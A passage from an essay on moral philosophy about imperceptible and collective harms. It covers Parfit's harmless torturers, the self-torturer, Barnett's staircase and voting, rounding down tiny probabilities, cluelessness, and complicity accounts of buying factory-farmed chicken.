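1. However many switches are on, the victim can't notice the effect of one more.
2. If the victim can't notice any difference, the pain is no worse.
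3. If the pain in one state is no worse than in a second, and the pain in the second is no worse than in a third, then the pain in the first is no worse than in the third.
4. So the pain with 1,000 switches on is no worse than with none.

The conclusion is absurd, so the argument for it must contain a mistake. If pain comes in exact amounts, the mistake is obvious, because a thousand increases that add up to 100 units of pain can't all be zero, as with the million chickens. But many people who find these cases puzzling doubt that pain comes in exact amounts.

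The argument also resembles the *sorites* paradox, or paradox of the heap, an old puzzle about vague words. Pulling out one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet a man who loses them all is bald. Philosophers still disagree about how to solve the paradox.

One could avoid the conclusion by denying the third premise, that "no worse than" is *transitive*. Parfit points out that this wouldn't excuse the torturers. If the relation isn't transitive, a thousand steps can together make the pain much worse even though no single step makes it worse, so a torturer can't prove his innocence by showing that he made nobody's pain worse.

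### Pain that gets worse unnoticed

Parfit answers that pain can become worse without the sufferer noticing. He holds that a pain is worse in the morally relevant sense if the person minds it more, or wants more strongly for it to stop. People make small mistakes when they describe their other experiences, so they could make them about this too. Each torturer then adds a little to the suffering of a thousand victims, and the total is as great as when each tortured one victim all day.

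Kagan finds this hard to believe. He accepts that there can be imperceptible harms to parts of a person's well-being that go beyond experience. But pain is bad because of how it feels, and a slightly higher current, or neurons firing slightly faster, isn't bad in itself. If the victim feels exactly the same with 778 switches on as with 777, Kagan can't see what has become worse.

That seems right if the two states feel exactly the same. But we know from the story only that the victim can't tell them apart, which is a weaker claim. A person might miss a small difference between two feelings, just as they might miss one between two shades of paint.

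Parfit uses a further case to test what makes pressing the button wrong. One morning only one torturer turns up, and the victims happen to be in about as much pain already, from natural causes, as 500 turns of the switch would produce. Knowing this, the torturer presses the button once. If he acts wrongly, it can't be because he belongs to a group that tortures people. Parfit thinks he does act wrongly, since it shouldn't matter whether other people or nature caused the pain he adds to. Anyone who thinks this torturer does nothing wrong must explain the wrong in the original case by what the group does, and Parfit grants that this explanation is less controversial than his own.

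### What would the victim say?

Kagan argues that the case as described is impossible, because the victim would have to notice at least one of the thousand steps. With no switches on, the victim would answer no to the question "Are you in pain?" If one more switch never made a perceptible difference, the victim would also answer no with one switch on, with two, and so on up to a thousand. But with a thousand on, the victim says yes, so the answer must change at some step.

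The change can be small. A confident "no" may become a hesitant one, or a victim who would have reported mild discomfort ten times in a hundred may now report it eleven times. The victim may also not notice the difference when comparing two neighboring states directly. For example, state 66 might feel the same as state 0 and state 67 might feel different from it, even though the victim can't tell 66 from 67.

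If Kagan is right, the torture machine works like the butcher's crates. Suppose the victim's answer changes at 20 of the thousand steps. Someone who doesn't know how many others have flipped their switches has a 2% chance of making the pain one degree worse. Over a thousand switches, the expected increases add up to 20 degrees.

Nefsky's reply appeared the same year, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). Barnett's *No Free Lunch* divides it into two parts, one for each way of reading Kagan's argument. If the argument is about the pain itself, and the questions to the victim only illustrate it, then it is a sorites argument, and Kagan has treated it as a simple proof that there can't be vague boundaries. Few people would accept the matching proof that a single hair makes the difference between bald and not bald. If the argument is instead about what the victim says,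 the answers must change somewhere, but Nefsky asks why every change in what victims say should indicate a change in what they feel.

The point about reports is fair, and Parfit's answer awkwardly depends on people being slightly wrong about their own pain, while Kagan's depends on them being right. But an argument from expected effects doesn't depend on perfect reports. If people who say "it hurts" eleven times in a hundred are even slightly more likely to be in worse pain than people who say it ten times, the extra switch increases the expected amount of pain. The point about vagueness is harder to answer, because someone who thinks that neighboring states never differ in pain will also reject this difference in probability.

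The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) sides with Kagan against Nefsky. It argues that these cases are always misdescribed, because either many of the acts make very small differences or a few trigger large ones. The expected effect is much the same either way.

Theories of vagueness are less favorable to either side. Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* describes one of them, *epistemicism*, as the view that a vague word always either applies or doesn't, though in borderline cases nobody can know which. Some exact number of hairs then marks the boundary of baldness. On another theory, *supervaluationism*, we could draw the line in many acceptable places. It is true that some hair makes the difference, because one does wherever we draw the line, but this isn't true of any particular hair, because which one it is depends on where we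 draw it. Gunnemyr argues that the main theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every collective harm case, which helps Kagan, but that the victim may be unable to perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter, crossing that threshold may do no morally relevant harm.

Kagan partly anticipates this. He would let people call the difference imperceptible as long as they agree that the victim feels different. That brings him surprisingly close to Parfit, since both would then accept that pain can change slightly without the victim being able to detect it by comparing the two states.

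Nefsky also doubts that expected harm would be enough to condemn the torturers. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* quotes her version with a single victim, in which each torturer's expected harm is a fifth of a barely perceptible amount. If each gets a nice back massage for taking part, the massage seems to outweigh this harm. The post replies that even a tiny increase in pain is serious if it lasts for decades. It adds that if the victim's agony outweighs the good of a thousand massages, the average switch does more harm than one massage does good. If the massages are worth more in total, the objection is to letting many small pleasures outweigh one person's agony, which has nothing to do with inefficacy.

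### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer (1990) has the same structure but involves only one person. As Asgeirsson tells it, someone wears a device that delivers a continuous electric shock, with settings from 0 to 1,000. No one can feel the difference between neighboring settings. The wearer may go up one setting at a time, collecting $10,000 for each increase. Every increase seems worth the money, but at 1,000 the wearer has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

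Selfishness and other people's choices can't explain this, because the same person gets the money and the pain. Quinn concluded that a person's rational preferences can be circular, and that the wearer should pick a stopping point in advance and stick to it, even when going one step further looks better. He thought the same advice would help people tempted by one more cigarette or one more bite. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman would let the wearer stop anywhere within a fuzzy range, because the wearer's goal of a relatively pain-free life is too vague to determine an exact setting.

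Circular preferences can cost a person money. If the wearer would pay $10 million and one dollar to get back to 0, someone could sell them that return, start the offers again, and gain a dollar each time the cycle repeats.

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning is mistaken and apply their diagnosis to moral puzzles about groups. Barnett counts them among the philosophers who hold that even a very small contribution has some chance of making a relevant difference. On this view, the wearer can't assume that each $10,000 comes without added pain, because each turn of the dial might bring a real increase.

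Luke Elson (2016) reaches a similar result through vagueness. Early increases are clearly worth the money, late ones clearly aren't, and there is no sharp line between them. This implies that going from 999 to 1,000 is a bad deal, even though it pays $10,000 and feels no different. Asgeirsson calls that counterintuitive, and it is, but if $10 million doesn't make up for going from 0 to 1,000, it would be even stranger for every step to be worth $10,000.

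### The travelers on the staircase

Barnett argues against a principle called No Small Improvement, which says that adding or removing one drop of water can't make a thirsty person's suffering better or worse. In doing so, Barnett tries to avoid both the sorites paradox and the question of what people would say.

Ten thousand thirsty travelers stand on a staircase, one on each of its 10,000 steps. Each step has a canteen. The first holds one drop of water, the second holds two, and so on up to 10,000 drops, which make a pint. Before they drink, the traveler at the bottom suggests that everyone else move down a step so that she can go to the top. Each of the others would lose only one drop, which doesn't matter according to No Small Improvement, and she would gain almost a pint. So the move should reduce the total suffering.

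But the move can't have made things better. There is still one traveler on every step, drinking from the same canteens, and we can suppose they all feel thirst in exactly the same way. After 10,000 such moves, each supposedly an improvement, everyone would be back on their original step.

The missing suffering is spread across the travelers who each lose a drop. Let s(k) be the suffering of a traveler with k drops. Someone who moves down from step k suffers s(k − 1) − s(k) more. Adding up these increases for steps 2 to 10,000 gives s(1) − s(10,000), because the terms in between cancel. This equals the relief that the traveler from the bottom step gets. Together, the 9,999 lost drops therefore matter as much as her thirst does.

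Even without the algebra, Barnett's argument needs only two assumptions: that total suffering falls if one person suffers much less and nobody else suffers differently, and that rearranging identical people changes nothing. Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson show in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions* how to strengthen the argument and how to use it to defend the transitivity of "equal suffering". They also suggest ways a defender of No Small Improvement could respond.

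The staircase shows that some drops relieve suffering, but not that every drop does, so it can't establish that a particular donor's pint will certainly help. It is also compatible with the view that, for many drops, there is no fact about whether they help. Someone who holds that view can say that the move down the staircase was never harmless, because wherever we draw the lines between degrees of thirst, some of the travelers cross one.

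### One car in a city

Parfit thought car exhaust was a close parallel to these cases. Most people would think it wrong to leave a car's exhaust filter unrepaired to save money if one other person then had to breathe all the dirty air. But many see nothing wrong with it if the dirt spreads across a city and nobody can notice the difference.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half a million cars give each of a million residents ten extra days of coughing a year. That makes 10 million days, or an average of 20 days per car. Divided among the residents, those 20 days come to about 1.7 seconds each.

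If imperceptible changes can't be harms, then this car harms nobody, and neither does any other car. Someone who holds this view could object only to what the drivers do together. On Parfit's view, the car makes a million people very slightly worse off, and if the harm rises steadily with the amount of exhaust, the total is about 20 days of coughing. He would say the same about a lone driver in a city already full of wildfire smoke, as he does about the torturer who came to work alone.

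On Kagan's view, most residents notice nothing, but each has a small chance of a real difference. If coughing increases only by whole days, that chance is 1 in 50,000, and the expected number of residents who cough for an extra day is 20. The city supports his view better than the torture machine does, because the machine's one victim may be nowhere near the point where a slight increase makes a real difference. A million residents differ in their lungs, their ages and the streets they live on, so some are almost certainly close to that point.

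If vagueness makes it indeterminate whether the car harms anyone, the driver still has some guidance. A post on the blog of the Uehiro Centre, an Oxford institute for practical ethics, compares two acts that there is no positive reason to do. There is definitely no reason against the first, but it is indeterminate whether there is a reason against the second. According to the post, one should choose the first. So a driver who leaves the engine running for no purpose should switch it off. It is harder to say whether the driver should make a useful trip, and the post leaves such cases open.

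Much of the damage from exhaust doesn't raise this puzzle, because an asthma attack either happens or it doesn't, and lung damage is harm whether or not the person can feel it. The puzzle applies mainly to effects that consist entirely in how something feels or looks, such as the gray sky over Kagan's factories. Kagan gives the same answer in that case. People who call the sky blue when the air is clean and gray when it is full of particles must change their description at some point as particles are added, so some factory's particle changes what they see.

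## May tiny chances and untraceable effects be ignored?

A person can accept the estimates of expected harm and still decline to act on them. By Bressler's figures, a long flight has between a 1-in-4,700 and a 1-in-2,200 chance of causing a death, and a traveler may say that sensible people treat a chance that small as zero.

Several philosophers defend a rule for ignoring tiny chances. Barrington (2022) describes the rule, and argues against it, in *Deontological decision theory*. Someone following the rule chooses a cutoff probability, treats any possibility less likely than the cutoff as having zero probability, adjusts the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and then decides as usual. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, so philosophers call it *Nicolausian discounting*.

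### Coin games and muggers

Bernoulli's suggestion was a solution to the St. Petersburg game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays the player $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Three-quarters of games pay $4 or less. But each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected payoff:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, so a player who cares only about expected winnings should pay any price to play once. If the player ignores chances below one in a million, they stop adding after 19 flips and value the game at about $19.

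Pascal's Mugging is a similar puzzle. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however unlikely the story seems, the mugger can promise enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes from such cases that we should round very small probabilities down to zero, whatever is at stake.

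Limited attention is another reason to treat tiny chances as zero. Nobody can list every remote consequence of buying lunch, and writers on public health often recommend ignoring risks below some minimum.

These are good reasons for a very low cutoff. With a cutoff of one in a trillion, Pascal might keep his wallet, but the traveler would still have to count the flight. The evidence behind the probabilities also differs. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* notes that the standard examples mix objective chances, like those of a coin, with subjective ones. Pascal's number for the mugger is little more than a guess, while the numbers for chickens and flights come from data on markets and death rates. Limited attention may excuse people from searching for remote effects, but it doesn't explain why they should disregard one that somebody has already estimated.

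### Boris and Doris

A cutoff also makes the verdict depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. Barrington imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who must never kill civilians but may ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.003. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of going astray. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people or one with 101. Boris faces one bad outcome with a probability of 0.004, so he may not fire. Doris faces two with a probability of 0.002 each, so she may ignore both and fire.

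The traveler can use the same trick. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, a 1-in-2,200 chance of causing a death this century counts. But by Bressler's figures, the chance of causing a death in any single year is at most about 1 in 60,000, even at the end of the century. A traveler who considers "a death in 2098", "a death in 2099" and so on separately can therefore ignore every one of them.

One might lower the cutoff whenever the list gets longer. Barrington answers with a third commander, Morris, whose missile is just safe enough to test. Someone then offers Morris a lottery with many different prizes if the test goes well. Each way of winning is very unlikely, so the cutoff has to be lowered or there will be no outcomes left to consider. But with the lower cutoff, the chance of an accident counts again and Morris is no longer allowed to fire, even though the offer only made the test more attractive.

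The rule also can't distinguish between risks below the cutoff. In another of Barrington's cases, a clinician may ignore risks below 1 in 500,000, and a dose of vaccine has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Adding a chemical turns the dose a pretty pink but raises that chance to 1 in a million. Both risks are below the cutoff, so the rule gives the clinician no reason to prefer the dose without the chemical. Similarly, a traveler with a cutoff of 1 in 1,000 would have no reason to pick the cleaner of two equally cheap and convenient flights.

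Barrington suggests that people who believe in absolute duties rule out any act whose total probability of violating a duty is too high, then choose the remaining act with the best expected value. This avoids the problem with Boris and Doris, but it keeps small chances in the calculation, so the traveler still can't ignore them.

### A million people and fifty deaths

Ignoring chances below a cutoff works worst when people run the same small risk many times. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, quotes Parfit's example of nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If there are many reactors with many components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon.

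A defender of cutoffs can reply that we should assess repeated risks together. The blog post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seatbelt as reducing the combined risk of many trips, which is large enough to count even if the risk on a single trip isn't.

That solves the problem for one person's repeated choices, but not for a million people who each do something once. Suppose each of them can save an hour by running a 1-in-20,000 risk of killing a stranger, and they all round the risk to zero. About 50 strangers die. The million people save a total of 114 years, but if each victim would have lived another 40 years, the victims lose 2,000 years. Each person could have calculated in advance that saving the hour would take an expected 17 hours or so of life from other people.

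The defender could assess all million choices together. It is then almost certain that somebody will die, so nobody may ignore the risk. But each person still needs to know how much of that risk to count, and dividing 50 deaths by a million people gives the original 1 in 20,000. The defender could instead call the 50 deaths bad luck and insist that everyone chose rationally. That is consistent, but it brings back the original problem, in which everybody follows a theory correctly and gets a result that none of them would want.

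### Giving the worst case more weight

One can reject orthodox expected value without rounding anything to zero. Expected value gives equally likely outcomes equal weight. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person may care more about the worse ones. In *risk-weighted expected utility*, which Buchak defends in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the other things that could happen. With two possible outcomes, the formula is

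value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is just p, this is ordinary expected value. Buchak's example is a woman called Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². A coin flip for 100 or nothing has an expected value of 50, but Rhoda values it at ½² × 100, or 25.

For games with more outcomes, Rhoda starts with the worst and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. This makes the St. Petersburg game worth 2 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $3, so she can turn it down without a cutoff. (The mugger could still win her over by promising more.)

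Now suppose that buying a chicken has a 1-in-1,000 chance of adding 1,000 birds to production, and that each added bird counts as −1. The expected value is −1, but Rhoda's value is −1,000 + 0.999² × 1,000, or about −2. Her caution roughly doubles the weight of the unlikely outcome, which here is the bad one.

But Rhoda also doesn't know how many billions of chickens farms will raise that year anyway. If the extra birds are as likely to come in a good year as in a bad one, she gives them almost double weight at the bad end of the ranking and almost none at the good end. The average weight is 1, so the value of the purchase is back to −1. Either way, this kind of caution doesn't justify ignoring the chance.

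The change from −2 to −1 also illustrates a practical drawback that the philosopher Rachael Briggs has pointed out. On Buchak's theory, part of a larger decision has no stable value of its own, so people can't simplify their lives by settling small choices one at a time. Anyone who wanted to ignore small chances to save attention will find this theory more tiring to follow than the orthodox one.

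### The chance of a decisive vote

Voting is a good test of whether to take tiny chances seriously, because the chances are much smaller than those of a flight and people have studied them closely. In Barnett's example, a voter who cares equally about everyone thinks that Daisy would govern better than Donald. Let N be the number of citizens, b the average benefit to each of them if Daisy wins, and d the chance that one vote makes or breaks a tie. A coin flip settles ties, so a decisive vote is worth half a victory:

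expected benefit = ½ × b × N × d

If d is at least 1/N, the size of the country cancels out and the expected benefit is at least half of b. The U.S. government collects about $10,000 per citizen each year. If Daisy would spend it 5% more efficiently, b is $500, and a vote for her is worth at least $250 to the public.

To show that d is often at least 1/N, Barnett supposes that a million other people vote and that Donald, who is behind in the polls, has a 10% chance of beating Daisy. Favorites who lose usually lose narrowly: in 11 of the 12 upsets in U.S. Senate races between 2010 and 2018, the margin was no more than ten points. Barnett assumes only that at least half of upsets are this close, so there is at least a 5% chance that Daisy gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains 50,000 possible tallies. A tie should be at least as likely as any of the others, because it is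 the closest to what the polls predict. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 5% ÷ 50,000, or one in a million.

*Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord, 2023) reaches a lower minimum for the chance that one vote is decisive, assuming only that the probabilities of the different vote shares form a single peak.

| Underdog's chance of winning | Minimum chance of a decisive vote (Barnett) | Minimum chance of a decisive vote (Ord) |
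|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5/N | 1/N |
| 10% | 1/N | 1/(5N) |
| 1% | 1/(10N) | 1/(50N) |

The philosopher Jason Brennan had reached a very different result. In his example, a candidate's victory is worth $33 billion, there are 122 million voters, and each has a 50.5% chance of supporting her. The expected value of a vote for her is then $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. Barnett attributes this tiny figure to the assumption that voters behave like independent tosses of the same slightly biased coin. With so many tosses, the result is practically certain to be very close to 50.5%, so the model gives the other candidate less than one chance in 10²⁶⁵² of winning what looks like a close race, even though real polls can be off by several points. Using Barnett's minimum, the same vote is worth about $135.

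Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, object that polls may be either roughly right or wrong by several points, with errors in between less likely. Suppose the polls put Daisy at 52%, but she will get about 48% if they missed a group of voters. The likely results then form two humps, and a tie falls in the dip between them. This is a fair objection to Barnett's guarantee, although Liron and Enoch don't show how often this happens, and the dip may be shallow. If each hump is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the chance of a tie among a million voters is still about 1 in 185,000, but with a standard deviation of half a point it falls to about 1 in 37 million.

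In safe seats, however, the underdog has almost no chance of winning, so the guaranteed minimum shrinks to almost nothing. In countries that elect leaders by state or district, a vote can also decide a state without deciding who becomes president, as the blog post *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) points out. In Ord's example, if the Democrats were doing so badly that California was tied, the Republicans would almost certainly have won the rest of the country already.

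According to 80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, a vote in a small, evenly split state can have a 1-in-3-million chance of deciding a close presidential election. 80,000 Hours thinks it is hard to give a meaningful figure for the safest seats. Someone who ignores every chance below one in a million would dismiss both votes, but the first could be well worth an hour in line. The voter in a safe seat is more like a customer of Richard's T-shirt business, who has good evidence that sales are far from the threshold.

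### A few seconds at the checkout

Another reason for ignoring one's effects is that nobody can trace them. *The Cluelessness Objection* (Chappell 2023) discusses an argument that the philosopher James Lenman published in 2000. In Lenman's example, a doctor centuries ago saves the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

Much smaller acts can have equally large consequences. A shopper who stops to read the label on a bag of lentils delays the people behind by a few seconds. Those people delay others, and eventually this changes the moment when some couple conceives a child. A different sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different person is born, and that person affects the timing of other conceptions. Over the centuries, such effects will be enormous compared with the suffering of one chicken, and nobody can say whether they will be good or bad overall. Lenman argues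 that if consequences determine what we ought to do, we have no idea what that is.

The usual reply is that the unknown effects cancel in expectation. We have no reason to think a few seconds' delay is more likely to produce a future dictator than to prevent one. If the two outcomes are equally likely and equally important, they add nothing to the expected value, so we can decide by the effects we can foresee. Broome treats the chaotic effects of a Sunday drive on the weather in the same way. Lenman thinks the good we can foresee is tiny next to such vast unknown effects. Chappell answers that the size of the foreseeable good is what matters, however large the unknown effects are.

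Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks Lenman understates the problem. Suppose God told you that arriving at the pub 17 milliseconds after a certain moment would lead to a future full of Buddhas and Einsteins, and arriving after 18 milliseconds to one full of Hitlers and Stalins. You still couldn't choose between them, because nobody can time their steps that precisely, a limitation Hájek calls clumsiness. He also doubts that there is any fact about exactly how history would have gone if you had done something else.

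His solution is to compare probabilities instead of histories. He uses the example of a Galton board, an upright board studded with pegs. A ball dropped from the top bounces left or right at each peg, and no one can predict where it will land. But many balls dropped from the same point form a bell-shaped pile under it, and if you move that point to the left, the pile moves left. An act is like moving the starting point, because it shifts the probabilities of different outcomes, and you can know which way it shifts them without knowing what will happen. These probabilities hardly depend on the exact millisecond at which you act, so clumsiness matters much less.

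Hájek illustrates this with an easy moral comparison, between donating to Oxfam and going on a killing spree. Buying a chicken shifts the probabilities far less, but the method requires only some reason to think they shift one way rather than the other.

### Reasons that point both ways

The cancelling reply works when the unknown effects are random. The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends it for those cases, but distinguishes them from *complex cluelessness*, in which we have specific reasons to expect a lasting good effect and others to expect a lasting bad one. For example, preventing child deaths from malaria might permanently increase the population. Some people think that would be good and others think it would be bad, and we can't settle the question by assuming that each side is equally likely to be right.

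Consumers can face the same difficulty. Someone who stops buying clothes from a poor country may weaken a cruel factory, but may also slow the growth that would have given its workers better options. That growth also tends to increase meat consumption and carbon emissions. Unlike the effects of a few seconds' delay at the checkout, these effects have known directions, but it is unclear how to weigh them against one another.

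Hájek thinks "indeterminacy" is often a better word for such cases than "cluelessness". If a person can only place each option's expected value somewhere in a wide range, and the ranges for two options overlap, it may be that neither option is definitely better and there is no hidden answer to discover.

Chappell would keep the original estimate until somebody offers a better one. A child's life is worth saving, and vague worries about population don't show otherwise. This approach is sensible when the worry is vague, but less convincing when there is good evidence of a large long-term effect and only its value is in dispute. Counting only the short-term effect then means choosing to leave out something that may matter more.

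Chappell adds that someone directing billions of dollars should probably investigate such questions, while a person giving a few hundred dollars may reasonably set them aside. This accounts for limited attention better than a cutoff does, because it depends on how much effort further inquiry would take and what it would achieve. It seems right for most shoppers too. But cluelessness doesn't especially favor the inefficacy argument, because if it removed the reason to skip the chicken, it would also remove the reason to save the child.

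### Learning without feedback

Experience doesn't correct mistaken beliefs about the impact of a purchase. Imagine two people who each buy a chicken every week for sixty years, or about 3,100 chickens. One believes that every purchase adds about one bird to production, and the other believes that purchases add nothing. Suppose each purchase actually has a 1-in-1,000 chance of adding 1,000 birds. Both shoppers will probably trigger a few of these increases, but neither will find out, because the store looks the same to them whether or not their purchases change production.

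The blog post *Does My Vote Matter?* makes a similar point about voters, who never learn that their own vote was decisive. Researchers can still estimate the chance by pooling many elections. Barnett describes studies that count each race won by fewer than 100 votes as one-hundredth of a race decided by a single vote.

The Galton board shows why pooling observations helps. Suppose moving the starting point shifts the average landing place by one bin, while single balls scatter with a standard deviation of ten bins. We can learn almost nothing from one ball about whether the starting point has moved. The average of 10,000 balls is accurate to about a tenth of a bin, which is easily enough to detect the shift. Similarly, evidence about the effect of one purchase has to come from data on many purchases, such as how much production falls when demand falls.

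Such data can also correct people who overestimate what they achieve. When a European gives up a short flight, whether this keeps carbon dioxide out of the air depends on the EU's surplus of emission allowances, which the traveler can learn about only from published totals.

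## Can a purchase be wrong even if it changes nothing?

The evidence so far suggests that buying a chicken usually has an expected effect on how many chickens farms raise. Even if it had none, many people would still feel that something was wrong with the purchase, and philosophers have offered several accounts of what that could be.

In one case, a shopper buys a factory-farmed chicken. In another, a dinner guest eats the last of a factory-farmed chicken that the host is about to scrape into the garbage. By assumption, neither act changes anything on any farm. Anyone who objects to the shopper but not to the guest therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on the effects of their acts.

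### Contributing to what a company does

Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, starts from the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's definition of complicity. A person is complicit in someone else's wrong if they voluntarily do something that causally contributes to it and know, or should know, that it does.

This seems to fit small sellers better than large ones. In Katz's example, Aisha admires an embroidered dress at Bob's cart in a mall, and Bob tells her that his slaves made it. Carla finds a similar dress at Big Box, a national retailer whose suppliers use child slaves. Bob may notice one lost sale. Big Box expects sales to fluctuate and has already planned to discount or discard some dresses, so Carla's choice changes nothing. If complicity required making a difference, Aisha could avoid it by buying a slave-made dress from Big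 Box instead.

Katz argues that a person can contribute to a result without making a difference to it. Suppose 10,000 strangers each throw a rock at a man. All the rocks hit him at once and he dies, though ten would have been enough. No single rock was necessary, but it is hard to believe that none of the throwers helped to kill him.

Legal theorists count an act as a cause of a result if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. If a measure needs three votes and gets four, each vote is a cause, because that vote and two of the others were just enough. Suppose Big Box would keep stocking the dresses as long as 10,000 people bought them, and a million people do. Carla's purchase and any 9,999 others make up a sufficient set, so Carla is one of the causes of what Big Box does. Someone who takes a discarded dress from the dumpster behind the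 store most likely isn't. On this view, our shopper is complicit but the dinner guest is not.

The trouble is how little this complicity weighs. Lepora and Goodin multiply the badness of the main wrong by the size of the contribution, which shrinks as more people contribute. Katz accepts that the result may be very small even when the main wrong is slavery, and so makes the verdict depend on what it would cost Carla to avoid it:

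- If an equally nice dress made by well-treated workers costs the same, buying the slave-made one is wrong.
- If the ethical dress costs three times as much, and Carla is on a tight budget and needs it for her daughter's first day at school, buying the slave-made one may not be wrong.
- If Carla can comfortably afford the higher price, Katz leans toward calling the purchase wrong but admits that people could reasonably disagree.

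Katz adds other reasons for Carla not to buy the dress, such as her own integrity and respect for the people who made it. But Katz describes the disrespect in buying it as a kind of offense rather than a clear wrong, and concludes that complicity won't show that such purchases are usually wrong, all things considered.

The argument about causes also contains a tension. Katz supports it partly by pointing out that Carla's choice could have been decisive if nearly all the other customers had stayed away. If that could realistically happen, her purchase has an expected effect after all, and if it couldn't, it is unclear why the mere possibility should count for much.

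### Belonging to a group that does harm

Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. The philosopher Frank Jackson replied in his 1997 essay *Which Effects?* that a consequentialist should judge each act by its own effects. On this view, a group can act wrongly even if none of its members does.

Parfit's suggestion also needs a way to decide which acts belong to the set. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why a person whose act makes no difference can't deny being part of the group that does the harm. Parfit proposed further principles to settle this, but later conceded that they left out the acts he was trying to include.

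The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people act together when each intends to do their part in a shared project, and that each member of the group then shares accountability for the results. His examples include the crews who bombed Dresden in the Second World War. A crew member who knows that the city will burn just as badly without him still shares accountability for the fire, even if he opposes the raid and flies only to avoid a dishonorable discharge.

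This explains very little about shoppers, though it explains a lot about bombers, because a person buying a chicken wants dinner and isn't trying to contribute to a shared project. Kutz recognizes this and calls the resulting harms "unstructured". Some philosophers have tried to find a shared project anyway. David Schwartz counts customers as part of the collective that makes and sells a product, and Adrienne Martin describes them as a group whose function is to signal demand. Katz replies that hardly anyone shops with either aim in mind.

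A person can also be accountable in Kutz's sense without having done anything wrong. Suppose you and a friend go on a picnic, and while you fetch the drinks, your friend spreads the blanket over a flower bed. You may owe the gardener an apology, since it was your picnic too, but you did nothing wrong.

Wieland and van Oeveren (2020), in *Participation and Superfluity*, drop the requirement of intention. On their account, a person participates in a harm by adding to its cause, provided that the harm occurs because enough other people add to that cause too. The cause might be carbon dioxide in the air or, in our case, the number of chickens sold. They hold that a person has a reason to avoid participating in a group that harms others, and a reason to participate in one that benefits others. The shopper participates by adding to sales, whatever their intention, but the guest adds nothing to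 sales and so does not participate.

### A quarter in the vending machine

Nefsky tests this account on a case where everyone can see that a contribution is useless. Two starving hikers come out of the backcountry near a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passerby has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill, and a third has only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter brings the total to $15.25, which still buys three.

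The person with the quarter counts as a participant on Wieland and van Oeveren's account because they can add to the money that feeds the hikers. But they seem to have no moral reason to put the quarter in. Nefsky thinks the account looks plausible for buying chicken or emitting carbon only because we implicitly assume that those contributions do some good or harm.

She gives a matching example for harm. Villains are flooding a canal to drown a man who can't swim, and you slip into the water to rescue him. Your body raises the water level by an amount that could not possibly matter. It would be odd to say that you have joined in drowning him, or even that the rise gives you a small reason to stay out of the water.

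Nefsky argues more generally that accounts run into one of two problems if they have no *instrumental* reason at their core, meaning a reason that depends on an act's ability to influence the outcome. The first is the *superfluity problem*, where the account works only if the act is useful after all. For example, pouring water into the cart for the thirsty men counts as doing your part in relieving their thirst only if the water could help to relieve it.

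If the reason to pour in the water is that doing so expresses solidarity, whether or not it helps, a donor could instead keep the water and wear a T-shirt that reads "I support the rehydration project!" This is the *disconnect problem*. The account no longer explains why people should do the specific thing that would help if enough of them did it. Similarly, if the only reason to leave a chicken on the shelf is to express concern for chickens, the shopper could buy it and put a sticker on the shopping bag. Wieland and van Oeveren's account has a version of this problem too, because they treat participation as all or nothing. On their view, a donor who adds one drop participates as fully as one who adds a pint, and a shopper who buys a single wing participates as fully as one who buys fifty birds.

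Nefsky also compares the thirsty men with a case where a perfectly reliable machine will fill the cart however much people donate. People should have more reason to give when the men's relief depends on what people do than when it is already certain. An account that ignores influence on the outcome can't explain this. In a later paper, *Participation and Degrees*, Wieland (2022) sets aside groups that would do harm only if more people joined than ever will, such as guests at a party too small to spread a virus. Nefsky notes that in the revised account, reasons grow stronger as the group's result becomes more certain. This makes them strongest when nothing anyone does can change the result, which seems backward for a theory about preventing harm.

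### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is that an act can be useful even when it makes no difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes causal contributions that help by making progress toward a result from those that are superfluous.

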